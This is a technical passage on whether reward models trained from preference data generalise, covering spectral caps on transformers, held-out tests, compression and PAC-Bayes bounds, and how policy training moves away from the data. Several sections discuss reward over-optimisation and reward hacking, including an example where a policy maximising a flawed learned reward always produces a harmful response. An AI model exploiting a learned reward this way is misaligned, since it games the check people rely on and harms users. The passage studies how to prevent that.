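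Computing singular values after every step is slow. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead approximate the cap with odd polynomials, which change each singular value separately and require only matrix multiplications. They also found that the optimiser matters. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, makes updates with a known spectral norm, so it is possible to calculate how strongly to cap after each step. With Muon, even weight decay enforces a strict spectral limit of 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength. AdamW's updates have no such limit.

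Capping the spectral norms limits the reward's sensitivity to both the weights and the input, because the product of those norms bounds both α1 and the input constant. In a plain network of L layers with all spectral norms at most 1 and inputs of length 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the input constant is at most 1, and α1 is at most √L.

These constants are small enough to make Theorem A.2 useful in at least one case. With 32 layers and no activation functions, α2 is at most 31. The condition α2/γ + α1·α2·B < 16α1² then becomes 295 + 175·B < 512, so B must be below about 1.2. A ball around zero needs a radius of about 360 to contain orthogonal hidden matrices of width 4,096, but one could instead use a ball of radius 1 around the starting weights.

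A network without activation functions can only compute linear functions of its input, though, so it is of little practical interest. With tanh units, a simple layer-by-layer estimate adds as much as 382 to α2, and the condition then fails for every B. With ReLU units, α2 is infinite whatever the cap.

### Residual connections and attention

A transformer adds each block's output to its input. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that if a block h has input constant K, then x + h(x) has a constant of at most 1 + K. For 64 blocks with K = 1, the bound for the whole network is 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

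Newhouse and colleagues avoid this by taking a weighted average instead of a sum. With N blocks, each one outputs

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·h(x),

which has a constant of at most 1 if h does. This works less well when the blocks are steeper. If each of 24 blocks contains two matrices of norm 8, a block's constant can be 64, and the limit for the network is about 3 × 10¹³.

Ordinary attention has no global input constant, so it needs a replacement. The options include:

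- Scores based on the squared distance between two transformed token vectors. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the resulting limit does not depend on the size of the inputs, but it still depends on the length of the text.
- Scores based on the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which *LipsFormer* uses. It also replaces layer normalisation, whose slope can become extremely large when a token vector's entries are nearly equal.
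- Dividing the scores by the vector dimension instead of its square root. Newhouse and colleagues use this version, which has a constant of 1 when the vectors entering attention have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, apart from a factor of 3 that they divide out because the same input serves as query, key and value.

A fourth option comes from *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). In slides on this work, Furuya defines an attention layer that updates a token x by subtracting η times a weighted average of the vectors Ay, where y runs over the tokens in the context and the weights are proportional to exp(xᵀAy). This update is a step of gradient descent on the logarithm of the average of exp(xᵀAy) over the context. The second derivative of that function is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay under the same weights, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and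 R² if no Ay is longer than R. With η at most 2/R², the step cannot increase the distance between two values of x if the context is fixed.

The main theorem is that transformers built from such layers can approximate any target that is 1-Lipschitz in both the token and the context. So in principle, the design excludes only targets that are too steep. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a good approximation with a network of practical size.

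Limiting individual weights is a poor substitute for a spectral cap. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds how much an attention layer's output can change when its weights change. For a layer with H heads and token vectors of N entries, if no token entry exceeds a and no weight exceeds b, each output entry changes by at most 3·H·a³·b·N³ times the largest change in a weight. With H = 32, N = 4,096 and a = b = 1, this factor is 6.6 × 10¹².

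### What the caps cost a transformer

Small networks can have a low Lipschitz constant with little loss of accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers to about 45% accuracy, one with a certified Lipschitz constant of 15.2 with respect to its input and the other with 7,618.8. The first kept more of its accuracy when they altered the images to mislead it. Their small transformer, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a constant below 2. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned.

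Internet text was much harder. The larger transformer had 145 million parameters and used the averaged residual connections and rescaled attention, with no layer normalisation. Training capped the weight matrices after every step. The constants in the table are for changes in the token vectors, with sizes measured as root mean squares.

| Model | Cap on each matrix | Certified constant | Accuracy | Validation loss | Training tokens |
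|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 3.28 | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 0.7 billion |
| Polynomial soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 | 2.8 billion |

The model with a constant of 10 is slightly more than half as accurate as the baseline. Its loss equals that of a uniform guess among about 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline required four times as much data and a constant of 10²⁶⁴.

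The true constant is probably far below 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, and the model trained stably without the usual normalisation layers. The caps therefore affected the network, but 10²⁶⁴ is the only constant available for a theorem that needs a proven one.

The smaller a reward model's input constant K, the larger the edits its certificate covers. If one response leads another by 5 points, moving the winner's token vectors by less than 5/K cannot reverse the ranking. This distance is 0.5 when K = 10, but when K = 10²⁶⁴ it is 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small to be useful.

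Even the model with a constant of 10 would not suit Theorem A.2 as it stands, because it multiplies its final outputs by 8. A reward head with the same cap and scale could give rewards between −8 and 8, which would make the minimum slope γ about 10⁻⁷. Reducing the scale to 1 would give α0 = 1, but would also limit every reward difference to 2.

A developer who starts from an existing language model would have to retrain it extensively to meet the bounds, or choose one that had norm caps from the start. In Llama-2-70B, the product of the query and key weights has an average spectral norm of 584, so capping the spectral norms of those matrices at 1 would change what the model computes.

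*BlockCert* (2025) states that real transformer blocks cannot currently be proved globally 1-Lipschitz in a useful norm, and treats the property as a modelling assumption. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified robustness comparable to that of convolutional networks.

The number of parameters does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu et al. (2026) scaled certified networks to billions of parameters and improved on earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% in certified accuracy at one standard test radius. But LipNeXt does not use attention. It combines orthogonal matrices with a fixed operation that shifts values across the image, and neither can lengthen a vector.

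### Smoothness penalties in reward learning

Reinforcement learning offers an older example of a spectral cap on a network that predicts rewards. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) limits the spectral norm of every layer in a value network, which estimates future reward. The paper estimates each norm with one step of power iteration, which can underestimate it, so the true norm may exceed the cap. The paper also tries penalizing local sensitivity, arguing that the value network needs to be smooth only near states where the learned model of the environment is uncertain.

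For language, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trains a reward model that gives a score after every token and penalises the squared difference between neighbouring scores. Most tokens add little information, so the score should usually change little from one to the next. The paper treats the next score as fixed when computing the gradient, so that each score moves towards the expected final reward. Minimising all the squared differences jointly would instead pull each score towards the average of the previous score and the expected next one. The paper reports less noise in the token-level scores, but the penalty limits neither α1 nor the input constant.

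The paraphrase penalty that Wu and colleagues tested gives a better idea of the tradeoff. It made the model less sensitive to edits but lowered its accuracy on unedited chat comparisons by about 3 points. Because the penalty is soft, the results don't show how accurate a reward model with hard caps would be.

Over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward rises while its answers get worse, is a separate problem that developers mostly address through the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a KL penalty on the policy as the most popular method as of 2026. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead penalise the gradient norm in policy training. They derive a link between flat optima and the reward model's accuracy, and report that their method did better than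 a KL penalty across a range of experiments. The method keeps the policy where the reward model is more accurate, but does not change the reward model's own constants.

A hard value bound would limit over-optimisation in one way, since no flaw in the reward model could raise a response's score by more than 2α0. But it would also limit the score gained from real improvements.

### What a smaller class excludes

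Suppose a reward model has a linear head of length at most B on frozen features of length at most 1, so that α0 = B. One response solves a maths problem correctly, and another is identical except for one wrong digit. Their features are 0.5 apart, so their rewards can differ by at most 0.5·B. Labelers prefer the correct answer 98.2% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward difference of 4.

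The table shows the best any head can do on this pair and the error bound from Lemma 3.1 for 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons, 95% confidence, λ = 0 and C = 1.

| Limit B | Largest reward difference for the pair | Highest probability for the correct answer | Error forced by the limit | Error bound from Lemma 3.1 | Largest possible error, 4α0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 36.0 points | 1.9 | 4 |
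| 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 25.1 points | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 10.1 points | 600 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | None | 1.8 million | 32 |

Only B = 1 gives a bound below the largest possible error, but it forces the model to understate the preference by 36 percentage points. B = 8 allows the correct probability, but makes the bound useless. At B = 2, the forced error adds 0.24 to the expected loss on this pair, and more data does not reduce it.

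The error can also spread to pairs that would fit within the limit by themselves. Suppose half the comparisons are of this pair and half are of a second pair, which has a true difference of 1 and features that are also 0.5 apart, but in a perpendicular direction. Matching both differences takes a weight vector of (8, 2). With B = 4, the best vector is about (3.7, 1.5), because the limit applies to the whole vector's length and a larger weight for one pair leaves less for the other. The model then gives the first preference a probability of 86.4% instead of 98.2%, and the second 68.2% instead of 73.1%.

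In these cases the true reward is outside the class. For a linear reward, the lemma's proof still works if we replace θ* with the vector in the ball that best fits the true choice probabilities, because moving from this vector toward any other point in the ball cannot lower the expected loss to first order. The same error bound then applies to the estimate's distance from this vector. The bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but it does not include the error caused by restricting the vector to the ball.

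This may not matter for ranking alone, since the correct answer still gets the higher reward in every row of the table. Policy training also depends on the size of the reward difference, because the training objective weighs it against the KL penalty.

A developer can check for this problem by training with a larger B and comparing the loss on held-out pairs. A clear improvement shows that the smaller ball excluded a better reward. A fitted vector whose length is exactly B is weaker evidence, because separable training data push it to the boundary even when the true reward is well inside the ball.

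## Guarantees that do not need the bounds

A reward model that violates all three bounds can still have a useful guarantee, as long as the guarantee is about its rankings or predictions rather than its parameters. The simplest way to get one is to test the trained model on comparisons not used in training.

### A held-out test

Suppose a developer has m fresh comparisons. Each one scores 1 if the trained model gives the labeler's choice the higher reward, and 0 otherwise. If the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, the average score estimates the model's accuracy on that distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

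|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

With 3,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.025. A model that ranks 80% of the test pairs correctly therefore has a true accuracy between 77.5% and 82.5%. The inequality holds for any network, because each pair is scored 0 or 1, however large the rewards are.

All the conditions concern the data. For example, if the 3,000 comparisons came from 83 rankings of nine responses each, only the rankings would count as independent draws, and the margin would be 15 points instead of 2.5.

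The developer also has to choose the model before looking at the test results. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that picking the best of M fixed candidates adds a log M term under the square root. The margin rises from 2.5 points to 3.3 for 20 checkpoints and to 4.2 for 1,000. This increase is small, but it covers only candidates that existed before the test. A developer who studies the test errors and then trains a new model needs new comparisons to test it.

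A test result also applies only to the kind of pairs tested. A Skywork model lost accuracy when Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats, but it would have passed any test on pairs in the original formats.

Finally, rescaling the rewards changes the predicted probabilities but not the rankings, so accuracy does not measure reward error. A test can measure the error in those probabilities if two randomly chosen labelers judge each pair independently. Let q be the model's probability that the first response wins, p the true share of labelers who prefer it, and y₁ and y₂ the two labels (1 or 0). The average of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) over labelers is (q − p)². The product always lies between −0.25 and 1, so with 3,000 pairs its average is within 0.031 of the true mean squared error, at 95% confidence. If the measured value is 0.01, the root-mean-square error in the choice probabilities is at most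 0.20.

This guarantee does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct, but dividing by γ to get an error in reward differences would again make it useless when the rewards have a wide range.

### Bounds that charge for description length

A held-out test uses up labels that could have gone into training. Compression bounds avoid this by starting from the model's training error and adding a penalty for its complexity.

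Before seeing the comparisons, the analyst gives each possible model h a prior probability P(h). Hoeffding's inequality then applies to every model at once, with each model receiving a share P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

true error ≤ training error + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

A convenient prior gives shorter descriptions more probability. If a code fixed in advance can describe the trained model in C bits, then log(1/P(h)) is at most C·log 2 + 2·log C, where the second term accounts for encoding the length. The number of parameters matters only through C, and how the developer found the model does not matter.

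A linear head with 4,096 weights stored at 2 bits each takes 8,192 bits. With 100,000 independent comparisons and 95% confidence, the penalty is 17 points. If the head ranks 80% of the training pairs correctly after this rounding, its true accuracy is at least 63%. This guarantee is loose but still better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

With a training accuracy of 80%, the guaranteed accuracy stays above 50% only if C is below about 26,000 bits, or roughly a quarter of a bit per comparison. A LoRA adapter with 40 million 16-bit weights takes 640 million bits, which gives a penalty of 47, although the largest possible error is 1.

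PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea from a single model to a probability distribution over models. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) states the standard version for reward models with a loss between 0 and 1:

average true loss ≤ average training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

P is the distribution chosen in advance, Q is the one chosen after training, and both averages are over models drawn from Q. For a neural network, a common choice is to centre P on the pre-trained weights and Q on the trained ones, and to add independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every weight in both. The KL term is then the squared distance between the two centres, divided by 2s².

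The noise replaces the gradient and curvature bounds. If the reward changes sharply with the weights, noisy copies of the model rank the training pairs badly, which raises the measured training loss. The guarantee therefore depends on the network's actual sensitivity near its trained weights rather than on an assumed worst case over the ball.

Full fine-tuning still fails this test by a wide margin. If training moves the weights by a distance of 17, as in the earlier estimate, keeping the penalty below 30 points with 100,000 comparisons requires s to be at least 0.09. A typical weight is about 0.02, so the noise would be more than four times as large as the weights, and the network would no longer work.

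### From language models to verifiable rewards

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first bounds of this kind with useful values for language models. Its method, SubLoRA, trains only a short vector, which a fixed random projection expands into the entries of LoRA's matrices. LoRA without the projection gave vacuous bounds on the next-token error rate.

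They also faced a loss with no upper limit, which they bounded by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess. The same method works for a reward model. If the predicted probability is a weighted average, with 95% of the weight on the model's own probability and 5% on one half, the loss on a comparison cannot exceed 3.7, however extreme the rewards are.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to larger models by counting tokens instead of whole documents as data points. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, then derived bounds on the pre-training loss that get tighter as models grow. That result depends on increasing the data in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas reward modelling usually uses a larger base model with the same comparisons.

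Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give the closest result to reward modelling in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests on code. The guarantee is for the trained policy, and the reward is the result of the program's check instead of a learned score.

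A policy's answers are random, which complicates the proof. Zhu, Alur and Kang use a known trick that adds random noise to the score of every possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling, but the noise does not depend on the model. The answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so the compression argument applies.

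Their pipeline separates learning the task from compressing the result. They first trained a teacher, an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers. The student has 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total, each rounded to one of five values. The bound's complexity penalty covers only the student.

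The penalties in the table come from the paper's formula at 95% confidence. They include an allowance for estimating the student's accuracy from a sample of 4,096 training prompts, with 64 answers each.

| Task | Training prompts | Student's size in bits | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
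| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This matches the reported range of 6 to 11 points. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the base model, and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the same small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average. An ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 1 on the same 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

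(The bound treats the pre-trained model as fixed before anyone drew the training prompts. Public maths problems may have been in its pre-training data, and in that case the guarantee does not strictly hold.)

The theorem still requires a bounded reward, a condition met here because an answer is either right or wrong. For a learned reward between −5 and 5, the penalty would be ten times as large in reward points, about 1.1 for the mathematics task. The penalty therefore grows linearly with the range, whereas in Theorem A.2 the dependence is exponential.

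A held-out test on 4,096 fresh prompts, with 64 answers to each, would also have given a tighter result, with a margin of 2.4 points. The compression bound is interesting mainly because it shows that a small enough update cannot have memorised its training data, which a test score does not show.

### Bounds for preference-trained reward models

No non-vacuous compression or PAC-Bayes bound seems to have been published for a reward model trained on human preferences. The linear-head example suggests that such a bound is achievable for a small head or adapter, if the model still ranks responses well after the weights of that head or adapter are rounded.

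*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in form. Its reward model infers weights for objectives such as safety and helpfulness, along with some features of each response, and then computes the reward from these. The paper gives a PAC-Bayes bound on the model's pairwise error. The bound's complexity term sums how far the inferred quantities depart from their priors over all N training comparisons.

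This sum grows with the data. If each comparison adds 0.5 on average, the sum is 0.5·N, and dividing it by 2N − 1 and taking the square root gives a penalty of about 0.5, or 50 points, however large the sample. The penalty shrinks only if the average departure also shrinks, although Liu, Xu and colleagues describe it as small for a large enough sample. Their claim that the bound is tighter than an ordinary reward model's rests on a verbal argument that the ordinary model has a fixed divergence that training cannot reduce.

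*VeriBound* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes theory to process reward models trained on labels from formal verification tools. These labels avoid the disagreement between labelers that makes preference data noisy. The paper reports bounds that are tight within a constant factor on six reasoning benchmarks. This describes how the bounds scale, but they could still be far above the real gap. A constant factor of 20, for example, would turn a real gap of 5 points into a bound of 100.

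### When a policy moves away from the data

All these guarantees apply only to new pairs that resemble the training pairs. Policy training breaks this condition because it searches for responses that score higher than those in the training pairs.

Tang and colleagues bound the damage. They assume that the true reward r* and the learned reward r̂ both lie between 0 and 1. Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability in the reward model's training data. The policy's average reward error equals the average of w·(r̂ − r*) over the training data, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

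|average reward error under the policy| ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of (r̂ − r*)²),

where both averages on the right are over the training data. The first factor is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 if the policy produces the same responses as the data source, and grows as the policy moves away.

The average of w² is simplest to calculate for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If no rewards tie, the average is N²/(2N − 1). The table uses a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 on the training data.

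| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the average reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Best of 16 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Best of 256 | 11.3 | 1.13 (vacuous) |

Reinforcement learning can move a policy further from the data source. The coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from that source. With an error of 0.1, the bound is therefore vacuous once the divergence exceeds 4.6, an average of 0.023 per token for a 200-token response.

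The theorem needs no bound on the network's gradient or curvature, but it does require a finite coverage coefficient. The coefficient is infinite if the policy can produce a response that the data source never would. The second factor is also a problem in practice because it is an error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge pairwise labels typically do not reveal. This squared error also includes each prompt's arbitrary offset. In the main text, they do not calculate the bound for any trained model.

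The full theorem adds one term for the sampling error from evaluating the policy on finitely many prompts and responses, and another for clipping, since developers often cap the log-probability ratios used to estimate the KL penalty. A low cap reduces the sampling error but changes the objective, and more data do not undo that change. Balancing these two effects gives a rule for setting the cap. With 3,000 prompts and four responses to each, at 95% confidence, the cap should affect about 8% of responses.

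A better proof could not remove the coverage coefficient in general. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response once in a million attempts. That response has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1, while every other response has a true and learned reward of 0.5. The root-mean-square error on the training data is then 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful response, so its coverage coefficient is 1,000 and the bound is 1, which equals the actual error.

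A held-out test of 3,000 comparisons would have a 0.6% chance of including the harmful response. Whether a KL penalty helps depends on its strength. The best policy under a penalty of strength 0.05 gives the harmful response about 2% of the time, but at 0.03 it does so about 95% of the time.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret (policy loss). But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a policy can do well on the learned reward and still have high regret. The paper also shows that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

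The most direct remedy is to test again after policy training. If labelers compare 3,000 of the trained policy's responses with the original model's responses to the same prompts, the measured win rate is within 2.5 points of the true one. This guarantee does not involve the reward model. Zhu, Alur and Kang use the same approach to test each of their four students on the other three tasks. All twelve results were non-vacuous, and nine guaranteed an improvement over the base model. Each test covers one fixed policy, so further training requires a new test.

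### What the three-bound theorems offer in exchange

| Guarantee | What it limits | Main requirements | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem A.2 | Weighted parameter error | Three bounds over the whole ball, true parameters inside it | Falls towards a residual term that stays |
| Held-out test | Error in measured accuracy | Fresh, independent pairs from the distribution of interest | Falls as 1/√m |
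| Compression bound | Gap between training and true accuracy | A short description in a code fixed in advance | Falls as √(C/n) |
| Reward-shift bound | Error in a policy's average reward | Rewards between 0 and 1, finite coverage, known reward error | Falls only if the reward error or the shift does |

The held-out test is the only one of these that routinely gives a tight bound on the error of a large trained reward model. But it can't predict, before anyone pays for labels, how the error will depend on the number of labels and the choice of pairs, which a theorem like A.2 is meant to do. A developer can estimate the effect of the number of labels by training on 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 comparisons and testing each model, but nothing guarantees that the trend will continue.

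Theory offers more guidance on choosing pairs, and some of it holds without the derivative bounds, such as Chen and colleagues' rule of raising the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix. For best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the main constraint. Their advice does not involve the weights.

They also suggest changing the model that generates the responses. When the loser is an independent sample and each response is improbable, the target reward gap between two responses is about (N − 1)·log(F₁/F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of generated responses that are no better than the first and second response, respectively. With N = 4, responses at the 60th and 50th percentiles have a gap of 0.55. If a different generator produces more responses of intermediate quality, moving the same two to the 80th and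 40th percentiles, the gap is 2.1. A developer can therefore make a distinction easier to learn by generating more responses that fall between the two in quality. This formula needs no value bound, but the theorems that extend it to the usual ways of choosing the loser assume a bounded class of rewards.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, model preference data as a graph in which comparisons and similarities between responses carry information about rewards. In theory, generating responses as a tree, where many responses share an opening and then diverge, reduces the uncertainty in the rewards by up to a factor of order log n/log log n compared with generating each one separately. Here n is the number of comparisons, and for 100,000 comparisons the factor is about 4.7 if the unstated constant is 1. In experiments on three language tasks, the tree-based method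 won an average of 65% of comparisons against the baselines.

Instead of the three bounds, the theory assumes that the pre-trained model relates the rewards of similar responses through logistic distributions with bounded parameters. This assumption is no easier to verify for a real network than a gradient bound, but a developer can test the resulting advice by collecting a small data set of each kind, training a reward model on each, and comparing the two models on the same held-out pairs.
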